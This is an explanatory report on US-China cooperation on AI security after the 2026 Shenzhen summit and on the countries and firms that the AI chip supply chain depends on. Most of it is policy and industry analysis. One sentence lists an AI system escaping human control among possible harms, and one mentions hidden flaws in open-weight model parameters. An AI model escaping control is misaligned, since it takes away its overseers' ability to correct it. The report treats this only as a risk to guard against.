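# Cooperating on AI security with states that hold different values, and the AI supply chains that tie countries together

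## What does it mean to cooperate on AI security across different political values?

Cooperation on AI security is joint work by governments to protect people and states from serious harm caused by artificial intelligence. Many of the governments that would have to take part are rivals, and they disagree about elections, free speech and how closely a state may watch its citizens. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to American AI chips, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Three days later President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The two agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should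 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Within one week, Washington had treated China both as too dangerous to have the best chips and as a country worth making promises with. Bessent saw no conflict, since the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", but it is less clear whether the two policies are compatible.

### The terms

AI security means protecting people and states from serious harm caused by AI. Such harm could come from attackers who use AI to break into a power company's computers, thieves who copy a valuable model, military systems that push a crisis towards war, or an AI system that escapes human control. *AI safety* is the older, looser phrase. It ordinarily covers nearly anything that can go wrong with an AI product, including a chatbot's bad medical advice, which involves no enemy or foreign state. Researchers also use "safety" to mean keeping very capable systems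 under control, and the two phrases overlap in that sense.

Translation blurs them further, because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi calls for coordination against the "safety risks" of AI. It is unclear from the English word alone which he meant, though he went on to say that AI must always remain under human control, which suggests the graver kind of risk. American official texts can also mislead, because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term most writers reserve for an AI that would outperform people at almost everything. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the talks they agreed to open that September,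 which the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

A model is the program at the core of an AI system, and its abilities lie in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers of most frontier models keep the parameters on their own servers, which is why theft is a worry. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them, and neither the developer nor a government can recall them afterwards. Any agreement between states about dangerous models is therefore far more effective before release than after it.

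Training and running AI models takes processing power, or compute. Most compute comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations that models need. Nvidia's H200 is an AI chip that Bessent described in November 2026 as the most advanced China could buy under licence. A company can also use compute without owning chips, by renting time over a network on chips in a data centre in another country.

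An export control is a law that forbids selling listed goods or technology abroad without a licence. A licence can carry many conditions. Under a US rule of January 2026, a seller's total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must check what each shipment can do before it leaves the United States. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, describe official guidance of 31 May 2026 under which a seller also needs a licence to supply advanced computing goods to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the firm itself operates elsewhere.

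### Which states, and whose values

Among states with different political values, China matters most by a wide margin. *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, describes the United States as by far China's largest competitor in AI and also its largest collaborator. No other pair of countries has as much to gain or lose from how they handle the technology. Russia's AI industry is much smaller, but Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and invaded Ukraine in 2022, so a misread signal from a military AI system there could do harm far outside its borders. The Gulf monarchies, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have hereditary rulers, but they are American partners that buy American chips and pay for very large data centres.

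In its chip rules, the United States seems to sort countries by where it fears the chips will end up, and only indirectly by how they choose their governments. The January rule in the Federal Register requires applicants to name any remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The list includes no Gulf monarchies. The November rule adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five more countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, which both hold competitive elections. It does so because American officials think chips are more likely than usual to leak through these countries to forbidden buyers.

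"Western values" usually means liberal-democratic commitments to free elections, free speech, independent courts and limits on surveillance. The term is geographically inaccurate, since Japan, South Korea and India are democracies outside the West. Brookings notes that Japan and South Korea play a critical part in American controls on chips and the tools that make them. Sharing these values does not reliably lead democracies to adopt the same AI policies. The Associated Press lists, among bills before the US Senate, a proposal to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

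A democracy's approach to AI can also change quickly while its constitution stays the same, as happened in the United States. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes how President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI was replaced in 2025 by Trump's order on removing barriers to American leadership. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse the development of AI.

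Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for the technology to remain under human control. The call for restraint came from the leader of the one-party state rather than the leader of the liberal democracy, which some readers might not expect. The two men may still want different things, since "human control" doesn't specify which humans would have control or whom they would answer to.

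Still, the differences behind the shorthand are real. Brookings lists China's use of AI for mass surveillance of its citizens, most notably Uyghurs in Xinjiang, among the reasons democratic governments began to scrutinize their research ties with the country. Camp and Bachman find that American and Chinese policy statements differ on the role of the United Nations and on the values that AI rules should express. An agreement between such governments would have to be one that each could accept for its own reasons, which philosophers, following John Rawls, call an overlapping consensus.

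### A ladder of cooperation

Cooperation can mean anything from a meeting to a treaty with inspectors. One way to rank these forms is by how much the parties must reveal and how far they limit their own freedom to act.

Dialogue is the least demanding form of cooperation. Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue in September 2026, and the White House said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks can achieve little. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, and Camp and Bachman call the outcomes modest.

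Another form of cooperation is warning each other about accidents. At the same September summit, China and the US agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Using the channel is harder for a government than attending a meeting, because it means admitting to a rival that an accident has happened. The channel is also narrow in scope. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met.

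At the next level of cooperation, governments exchange the methods that developers or states use to test what a model can do before its public release. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was a statement of intent, and he also warned that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

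Joint research goes further, because people who work together learn how the others think as well as what they have found. According to a Brookings paper, China and the United States became each other's largest partner in AI research over more than two decades, through university places, conferences, shared papers and American corporate laboratories in China. Security was a small part of this research at best, and for most of the period universities, companies and individual researchers chose their own partners. The paper grew out of discussions that included a roundtable in December 2021, and the ties may well have weakened since. It recommended weighing projects by their risks, an approach it said would often stop short of a complete break.

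These ties also show that countries do not always go through the stages of cooperation in order. Chinese and American scientists were writing papers together long before their governments held their first official meeting on AI.

The highest level of cooperation is a binding limit with checks. AI has no working example, but nuclear arms control does. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. No AI agreement between Washington and Beijing comes near that. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen pledge extends that limit to other major military action. Neither came with any announced means of checking. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that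 neither side has explained how the Shenzhen pledge will work. Promises like these rank some way below binding limits with checks, but they may still be worth having, if only because a government that breaks one will have to explain itself.

### Dependence and the case for cooperation

People who favour cooperation with China often begin from trade. At a gala dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, the committee's executive vice chair, Evan Greenberg, said that rivalry should not become the only thing that defines the relationship, "particularly in this era of technological revolution and deep global interdependence". Shi and Liu reported the remark for Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026). It would be unfair to expect a full argument from a line in a dinner speech,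 but the remark combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that the two economies, including their AI industries, depend on each other, and the second is that their governments should therefore work together.

Bessent, speaking at the same dinner, accepted the first claim but drew a different conclusion from it. He said the American economy had "grown too dependent on foreign supply" and that both countries needed the United States to rely less on China. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same guests that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation". Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, reports both speeches. Neither man disputed how much the countries traded, but they disagreed about what to do about it. Bessent calls his policy "de-risk, not to decouple", which means reducing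 the dangerous kinds of dependence while continuing to trade.

Dependence also gives governments something to threaten each other with. In September 2025 the United States introduced its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions from blacklisted firms to companies that those firms own by half or more. On 9 October China announced export controls on rare earths, seventeen metals that are used in magnets, chipmaking equipment and weapons and are mostly refined in China. Within weeks the two governments made a deal. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* describes it as a one-year suspension of the American rule in exchange for a suspension of the Chinese controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes a stronger Chinese commitment, to "effectively eliminate"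 the controls. A year later, American negotiators were still pressing Beijing to carry out its promises on rare earths. In June 2026 Bessent warned that any attempt to "weaponise supply chains" would meet with retaliation, and said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

Mutual need led the two governments to negotiate in 2025, and they agreed to a truce over the trade measures they were using against each other. That truce gives neither side a reason to warn the other about an AI system that has escaped control. The argument that countries should cooperate on AI security because they need each other's goods requires at least two more premises: that AI poses some danger neither country can keep out on its own, and that helping a rival by working with it against that danger would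 not do more harm than the cooperation prevents. Both are claims about AI that trade figures can't establish, so a minister could accept every fact about the supply chain and still decide to stockpile minerals, build chip plants at home and talk to nobody.

The argument also fails for countries that trade little. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little in 1987, but they signed the missile treaty because both feared the missiles. If AI is dangerous in a comparable way, the case for cooperation would hold even between two countries that bought nothing from each other.

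Trade may still matter indirectly, by giving a government something to lose if relations break down. In November 2026, Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back chip restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, and some of his critics would see such restraint in enforcing an export control as a drawback of dependence.

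## Which countries does an advanced AI system depend on?

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California and owns no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors on Dutch machines and joins each one to memory that usually comes from South Korea. Other Taiwanese firms build the finished chips into servers. The data centres contain magnets, lasers and optical fibres, and China refines most of the metals needed to make them. Links like these were a large part of what Greenberg and Bessent meant when they spoke in New York about how much the two economies depend on each other. Some would take weeks to replace and others more than a decade.

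Market share alone is a poor guide to whether a supplier is a chokepoint. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China curbed exports, American shops ran out. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman (2026) uses this episode in *How to Fight an Economic War* to argue that a dominant supplier is a chokepoint only if its customers can't find a substitute quickly. Market shares are also calculated in different ways. Some are based on tonnes, others on revenue or the capacity of plants that may be idle, so a 90% share at one stage of a supply chain and a 70% share at the next aren't strictly comparable.

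### Minerals and gases

An AI processor is mostly silicon, which is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust but is hard to make pure enough for chips. Manufacturers melt refined silicon in crucibles lined with very pure quartz and draw out a single crystal. Much of that quartz comes from a few mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024 and halted mining until October, but chip production elsewhere continued because manufacturers held stocks. Geology explains why the quartz supply is so concentrated, but it explains little of the concentration elsewhere in the supply chain.

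Rare earths are fairly plentiful, and the magnets made from them go into hard drives, cooling fans and the motors that position wafers inside chipmaking machines. China's share of world output is larger at each stage of production. In 2024 it was 60% for mining the magnet metals, 91% for refining them and 94% for making the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which counts all rare earths by weight, reports that China mined 270,000 tonnes in 2025, compared with 51,000 in the United States and 29,000 in Australia. China's refining share had fallen to 85% by 2025, after new American projects opened and Malaysia raised its output, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

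The same pattern holds for other minerals. The US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) ranks China as the world's largest producer of 39 of the 74 mineral commodities it produced in 2023, although China's share of world reserves was much smaller than its share of output.

Refiners outside China have more trouble with expertise, costs and equipment than with ore. Rare earths are chemically similar, so separating them takes many stages and a lot of practice. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that a mineral refinery outside the leading countries costs 20% to more than 150% more to build than one inside them, and about 50% more to run. Chinese refiners have nearby magnet factories that buy their output and equipment makers that know the process, while newcomers have to import the machinery.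 Only one company outside China sells the equipment for one widely patented method of strengthening magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. High-tech customers also have to certify a new plant's output, which can take a long time. China made only about half of the world's magnets in 2005 and has taken twenty years to reach its present position.

Fishman says a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, but Bessent has predicted that the United States can break China's hold on the supply chain in two years. The nine-year figure applies to mining, the stage where China is weakest. Building mines alone would leave much of the ore going to China for processing. The IEA expects refineries outside China, including planned ones, to handle about two-thirds of what mines outside China produce by 2035, and magnet plants outside China to handle about a third.

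Gallium production is even more concentrated. China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, measured by weight before final purification, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026). AI processors need hardly any gallium, but it is used in lasers that carry data along optical cables and in some circuits that convert power. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains on average 50 parts per million of gallium, so a gallium producer needs an aluminium industry to supply it. The market is small, with American imports of the metal worth about $15 million in 2025. The United States stopped primary production in 1987, and Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany all stopped between 2013 and 2016.

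China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. American gallium imports still more than doubled in 2025, at a unit price about 30% higher. Buyers evidently found other sellers, but China makes nearly all primary gallium, so some of what they bought may well have come from there.

The outcome was different for germanium, which is used in the glass of optical fibres. After a similar Chinese ban, the United States imported 67% less germanium metal in 2025 than the year before. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that the price in Europe rose from $3,150 to $5,380 a kilogram between January and October. More than 90% of the world's germanium refining capacity is in China, according to S&P Global (2026), but capacity measures only what plants could produce. Tolcin calls the figures for actual output limited and hard to verify, because most producers don't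 publish them.

Chip plants use helium to cool wafers and to keep air away from them. Helium comes from a few natural gas fields. Goodin (2026) estimates in *Helium and Rare Gases* that the world produced 190 million cubic metres in 2025, including 81 million in the United States and 63 million in Qatar. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, a category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

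The war in Iran began in February 2026 and cut off about 30% of the world's helium. Other non-reactive gases exist but would cost far more, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Chipmakers found another seller instead. By July, about five months later, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. The switch left Taiwan's chip plants more dependent on the United States, which was worried enough about supply to class helium as a critical material that October, according to St. John (2026) in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

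### Wafers, software and machines

Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, have for years made roughly half of the world's silicon wafers, the polished discs on which chips are built. Taiwanese, German and South Korean firms make most of the others. Japan's position is stronger in some chemicals. Its firms supply most of the light-sensitive coating, or photoresist, that EUV machines need, and Ajinomoto makes the insulating film inside the base beneath nearly every high-end processor.

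These markets are fairly small, and a supplier's mistake can be very expensive for the customer. A trace of the wrong metal in a chemical can ruin wafers that have already spent weeks in the plant, and nobody may notice until the finished chips fail. A chipmaker therefore tests a new supplier's product for months, often for more than a year, before using it in volume. After that, it has little reason to test another supplier's product to save a few cents per chip.

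Engineers use specialised design software to arrange the transistors on a chip, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor has about 208 billion of them. The three leading software suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German owner and large American operations. Chinese chip designers still depend on all three, according to a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China and campaigns for tighter export controls. The software companies work with the leading factories to test their tools on each new manufacturing process. A designer who used an untested tool might discover its errors only months later, when faulty chips came back from the factory.

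Fishman estimated in 2026 that Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips. Market share probably understates the use of chips such as Google's, which Google designs largely for its own data centres. Nvidia's market share is partly due to CUDA, its software system for running calculations on its chips. Programmers have been writing for CUDA since 2007, and moving to a rival's chip means rewriting and retesting some of that code. The House committee describes most Chinese AI firms as still tied to CUDA, while the Chinese alternatives come from about a dozen chipmakers whose software is mutually incompatible.

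The supply chain is narrowest at extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, where ASML of the Netherlands is the only seller. Its machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The tin turns into hot plasma and gives off EUV light, which mirrors gather and focus to print the pattern on the wafer. The German firm Trumpf builds the laser, and Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors, which have to be smooth almost to the width of an atom. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego develops the light source. A government that wanted its own EUV industry would have to reproduce the work of all these firms and then make the parts run together reliably in a factory.

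ASML took about two decades to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, with funding from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. A second manufacturer would face the same costs and compete with ASML for only a handful of customers.

American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron lead in much of the other equipment, which deposits thin layers, etches them away and inspects the result. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from these four firms and ASML, according to the House committee. China also accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, up from 26% in 2022. The committee rightly presents the spending as evidence that China depends on these companies, but ASML also depends on China for most of its deep ultraviolet sales.

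### Making the processor and its memory

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, forecasts a lower share for TSMC in 2026, 44%, because IDC also counts companies that make chips of their own design. Both figures cover simple chips for cars and televisions as well as AI processors. TSMC's share of the most advanced AI processors is almost certainly higher than either figure, since Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all rely on it.

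One reason for this is that a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and only a company with many large customers can keep it full. The other is that foundries improve with practice. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over several months, and a small fault at any step reduces the yield, the proportion of chips that work. Engineers raise the yield by finding the faults one at a time. The foundry with the most wafers finds them soonest, which lowers its costs and brings it more customers.

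TSMC has competitors that can make very advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had products on sale in the first quarter of 2026 made with what the industry calls 2-nanometre processes, before TSMC's first such products. This doesn't show that they could make Nvidia's chips at short notice. Each foundry has its own design rules, so a customer who changes foundry has to redesign the chip, wait for test wafers and correct the errors, which commonly takes more than a year. Samsung and Intel also have far too little spare capacity to take over TSMC's orders. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its leading-edge production is still in Taiwan.

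The finished processor then goes to packaging, which used to be a cheap last step and is now a bottleneck. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts the processor and its stacks of HBM side by side on a slice of silicon with thousands of fine connections between them. TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng. Packaging can also take a chip across another border. Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, according to the investment bank Bernstein's reading of Korean trade data.

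Only three companies make HBM in large volumes. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. Bernstein estimated its third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reported for the South Korean outlet iNews24 in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

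This is real competition for companies buying memory, but it changes much less for governments worried about dependence, because both leaders are South Korean. Their combined share rose from 79% to 83% over the same year. Micron is American, though it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

HBM is hard to make because a dozen or so memory chips have to be thinned, stacked and connected vertically, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. Experience matters here, as it does at TSMC. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, also for iNews24, explains that Samsung took a risk by using a new memory process for HBM4, the latest generation, since steady yields are harder to get from a process a factory hasn't run before. Customers also test each generation before they accept it. SK Hynix, then the market leader with years of sales, had trouble with HBM4's data signals, which delayed customer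 approval and pushed its volume production into the third quarter of 2026. A company new to HBM should expect at least as much trouble.

New factories won't relieve the shortage soon. 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's research, says that the main new memory plants aren't expected to start production until 2028. Revenue from DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but shipments grew by only about 4%, so buyers were paying several times as much for almost the same quantity. China's CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market, but the House committee reports that the company had not begun to mass-produce HBM.

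### From chip to data centre

Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble most AI servers. The work is demanding because a single rack in Nvidia's Blackwell generation can link 72 processors and needs liquid cooling. But server assembly is easier to move than chipmaking. Taiwanese firms already assemble servers in Mexico and the United States, and a new assembly line can open within a year or two.

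Power equipment takes longer to get. A large AI data centre needs transformers, switchgear and often its own gas turbines. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan build most large gas turbines. Buyers of big transformers often wait two to four years, because manufacturers build them largely to order and were slow to expand after decades of flat demand. Copper makes up 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA, and China had half of the world's copper smelting capacity in 2025.

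According to Fishman, four American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, hold more than 70% of the world market for cloud services. That share covers all rented computing, including email and company databases, and reflects who owns the machines, not where they are or who uses them. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. If the reports are right, a Chinese firm was using chips designed in America, made in Taiwan and located in Malaysia. The Gulf monarchies are becoming another location for such chips, and a campus planned in Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts of power.

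Data centres cluster in the United States because the largest cloud companies and AI developers are there and can raise enormous sums. But Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that slow permits and limited power in the United States could let countries with available power and fewer restrictions build data centres faster.

### Researchers, papers and shared models

Ideas cross borders more easily than chips do. Egan contrasts compute, which is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain, with algorithms and know-how, which governments find very hard to contain. By the estimate Egan uses, better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. Researchers learn of many such improvements from published papers or from colleagues who change jobs.

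The most complete data on joint AI research between Europe and China are several years old. *AI entanglements*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, identified 36,951 English-language AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 with at least one author at a European institution and at least one at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong. British institutions took part in about 47% of them. Joint papers grew from around 5% of Europe's AI output in 2017 to around 10% in 2021. In Britain the share reached 21%.

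China appears to rely less on joint research. Papers written with Europe rose from 6% to 8% of its English-language AI research over the same period, and even that overstates their share of all Chinese AI research, because about 80% of Chinese AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals, which MERICS left out. This evidence suggests that Britain would lose more than China if the collaboration ended. However, the figures may reflect researchers moving abroad as much as countries depending on each other. MERICS classified authors by their institution and suspects that many of the "European" authors were Chinese students and researchers working in Europe. About half of the papers disclosed their funding, and 80% of those had Chinese funders.

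MERICS found that 16,386 papers, 44% of the total, had a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties to. It doesn't treat all of these papers as dangerous, since military-linked universities also work on medicine and the environment. It recommends looking at the subject of the research as well as the partner.

The same study cites a database with 64,325 joint papers between China and the United States from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as the next pair, Britain and the United States. All these counts end before or around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, by which time some joint laboratories had already closed.

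Papers are also a rather indirect measure of dependence. MERICS says Chinese-born researchers play a crucial part in American AI research. Many of them work for American universities and companies, so their papers don't count as international collaboration. Individual scientists, more than formal agreements between universities, drove most of the joint work with Europe. A government would find it much harder to rebuild a research group whose members had gone home than to cancel an agreement.

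Software also ties the countries together. PyTorch, now the most common set of tools for building AI models, began at Meta and is open source, so anyone may read, use and change its code. Chinese and American laboratories both build on it, and programmers in many countries contribute improvements. Nobody can easily withdraw the code once others have copied it.

Open-weight models work in much the same way, and China is a major supplier. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and with roughly the same performance, as Egan recounts. Western companies soon began to build on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service system because it was good, fast and cheap. One company's choice doesn't show how common this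 is, and download figures are only a rough guide, since one download may serve a student's experiment or a product with millions of users. When people run a model on their own machines, its developer usually can't know what they do with it.

American work went into some of these models in turn. Many people in the field believe that R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or conversations among engineers, and the House committee accuses Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale. An American firm that runs a Chinese model may therefore be using a system that got some of its ability from an American model, and the developer may have trained it on American chips.

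A company that relies on an open-weight model depends on the model's developer less than a chipmaker depends on ASML. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, users would lose only later versions and timely fixes, and they could move to another model after a few weeks of testing. They would still have to worry about hidden flaws in the model's parameters, which are hard to find and stay in every copy.

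### How long would a replacement take?

The times below assume that buyers lose the main supplier completely and will pay a high price for a replacement. The times for rare-earth mines, helium and HBM are based on the cases above. The others are rougher estimates based on how long companies usually take to build plants and approve new products.

| Stage | Main countries | Time to replace a lost supplier |
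|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | United States | Stocks cover weeks or months; new sources could take years |
| Rare-earth refining and magnets | China | Two years on the most hopeful forecast; about nine for a typical new mine |
| Gallium and germanium | China | Months for small amounts through other sellers; several years for new plants |
| Helium | United States, Qatar | About five months for Taiwan's change of main source in 2026 |
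| Wafers and chemicals | Japan | One to three years |
| Design software | United States, Germany | Several years |
| AI chip design | United States | One to three years, including the move to other software |
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with German and American parts | A decade or more |
| Fabrication and packaging | Taiwan | More than a year to redesign one chip for another foundry; many years to match TSMC's volume |
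| HBM | South Korea, United States | At least two years, since major new plants open in 2028 |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, with plants in Mexico and the United States | One to two years |
| Transformers and turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | Two to four years |
| Cloud data centres | United States | One to three years, if chips and power are available |
| Joint research | China, United States, Britain | Years, where a research group has broken up |
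| Open-weight models | China, United States | Weeks; existing copies keep working |

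## Could any country build advanced AI alone?

Replacement times for single suppliers understate the difficulty of losing all of them at once. A new chip plant needs machines, chemicals and wafers, and the country would have to learn to make those too. As of December 2026, no country could make all of this itself and keep up with the best AI models. China has done the most to prepare. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that China should build AI hardware and software that it controls completely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

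Politicians use "self-sufficiency" for several aims with very different costs. A government may want to make everything at home. It may only want to get through a supply cut-off of a year or two, for which stockpiles could be enough. Or it may want a second seller of some product, so that a rival can't monopolize it.

### China's chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would produce a little under 4% as much computing power. The gap is probably wider in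 practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and gets less out of each chip.

Chinese companies want more Ascend chips than Huawei can deliver. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of one model in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei recently raised that model's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Some of that growth comes from higher prices, so it overstates how much more computing power Chinese customers are getting.

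SMIC makes the processors for these chips without EUV machines, which it can't buy. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. By Epoch's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Huawei's designs provide some indirect evidence. The Ascend 950 has two pieces of processor silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 each in its predecessor. A single defect can ruin a whole piece, so smaller pieces waste less of the wafer. Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei made them smaller.

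The Chinese chipmaker SMIC seems to have enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend AI processors, but Huawei is short of the memory they need. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies.

### Chinese memory

Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in Epoch's estimate for 2026, half use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM. About 510,000, or a third, depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

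CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. In late October 2026, it planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the previous generation. These figures come from a Reuters report that relied on two unnamed people, as relayed in Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026). If they are right, Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026, unless many of those chips use an older generation of HBM.

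If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects its output to reach around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) reached a similar result. Even assuming that Huawei would make 4 million chips in 2027, far more than most analysts expected, McGuire put its output at only 2% of Nvidia's computing power. McGuire argues for keeping export controls, while Epoch's analysis makes no such recommendation, so their agreement makes the estimates somewhat more credible. However, both rely heavily on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, and either company could miss its targets.

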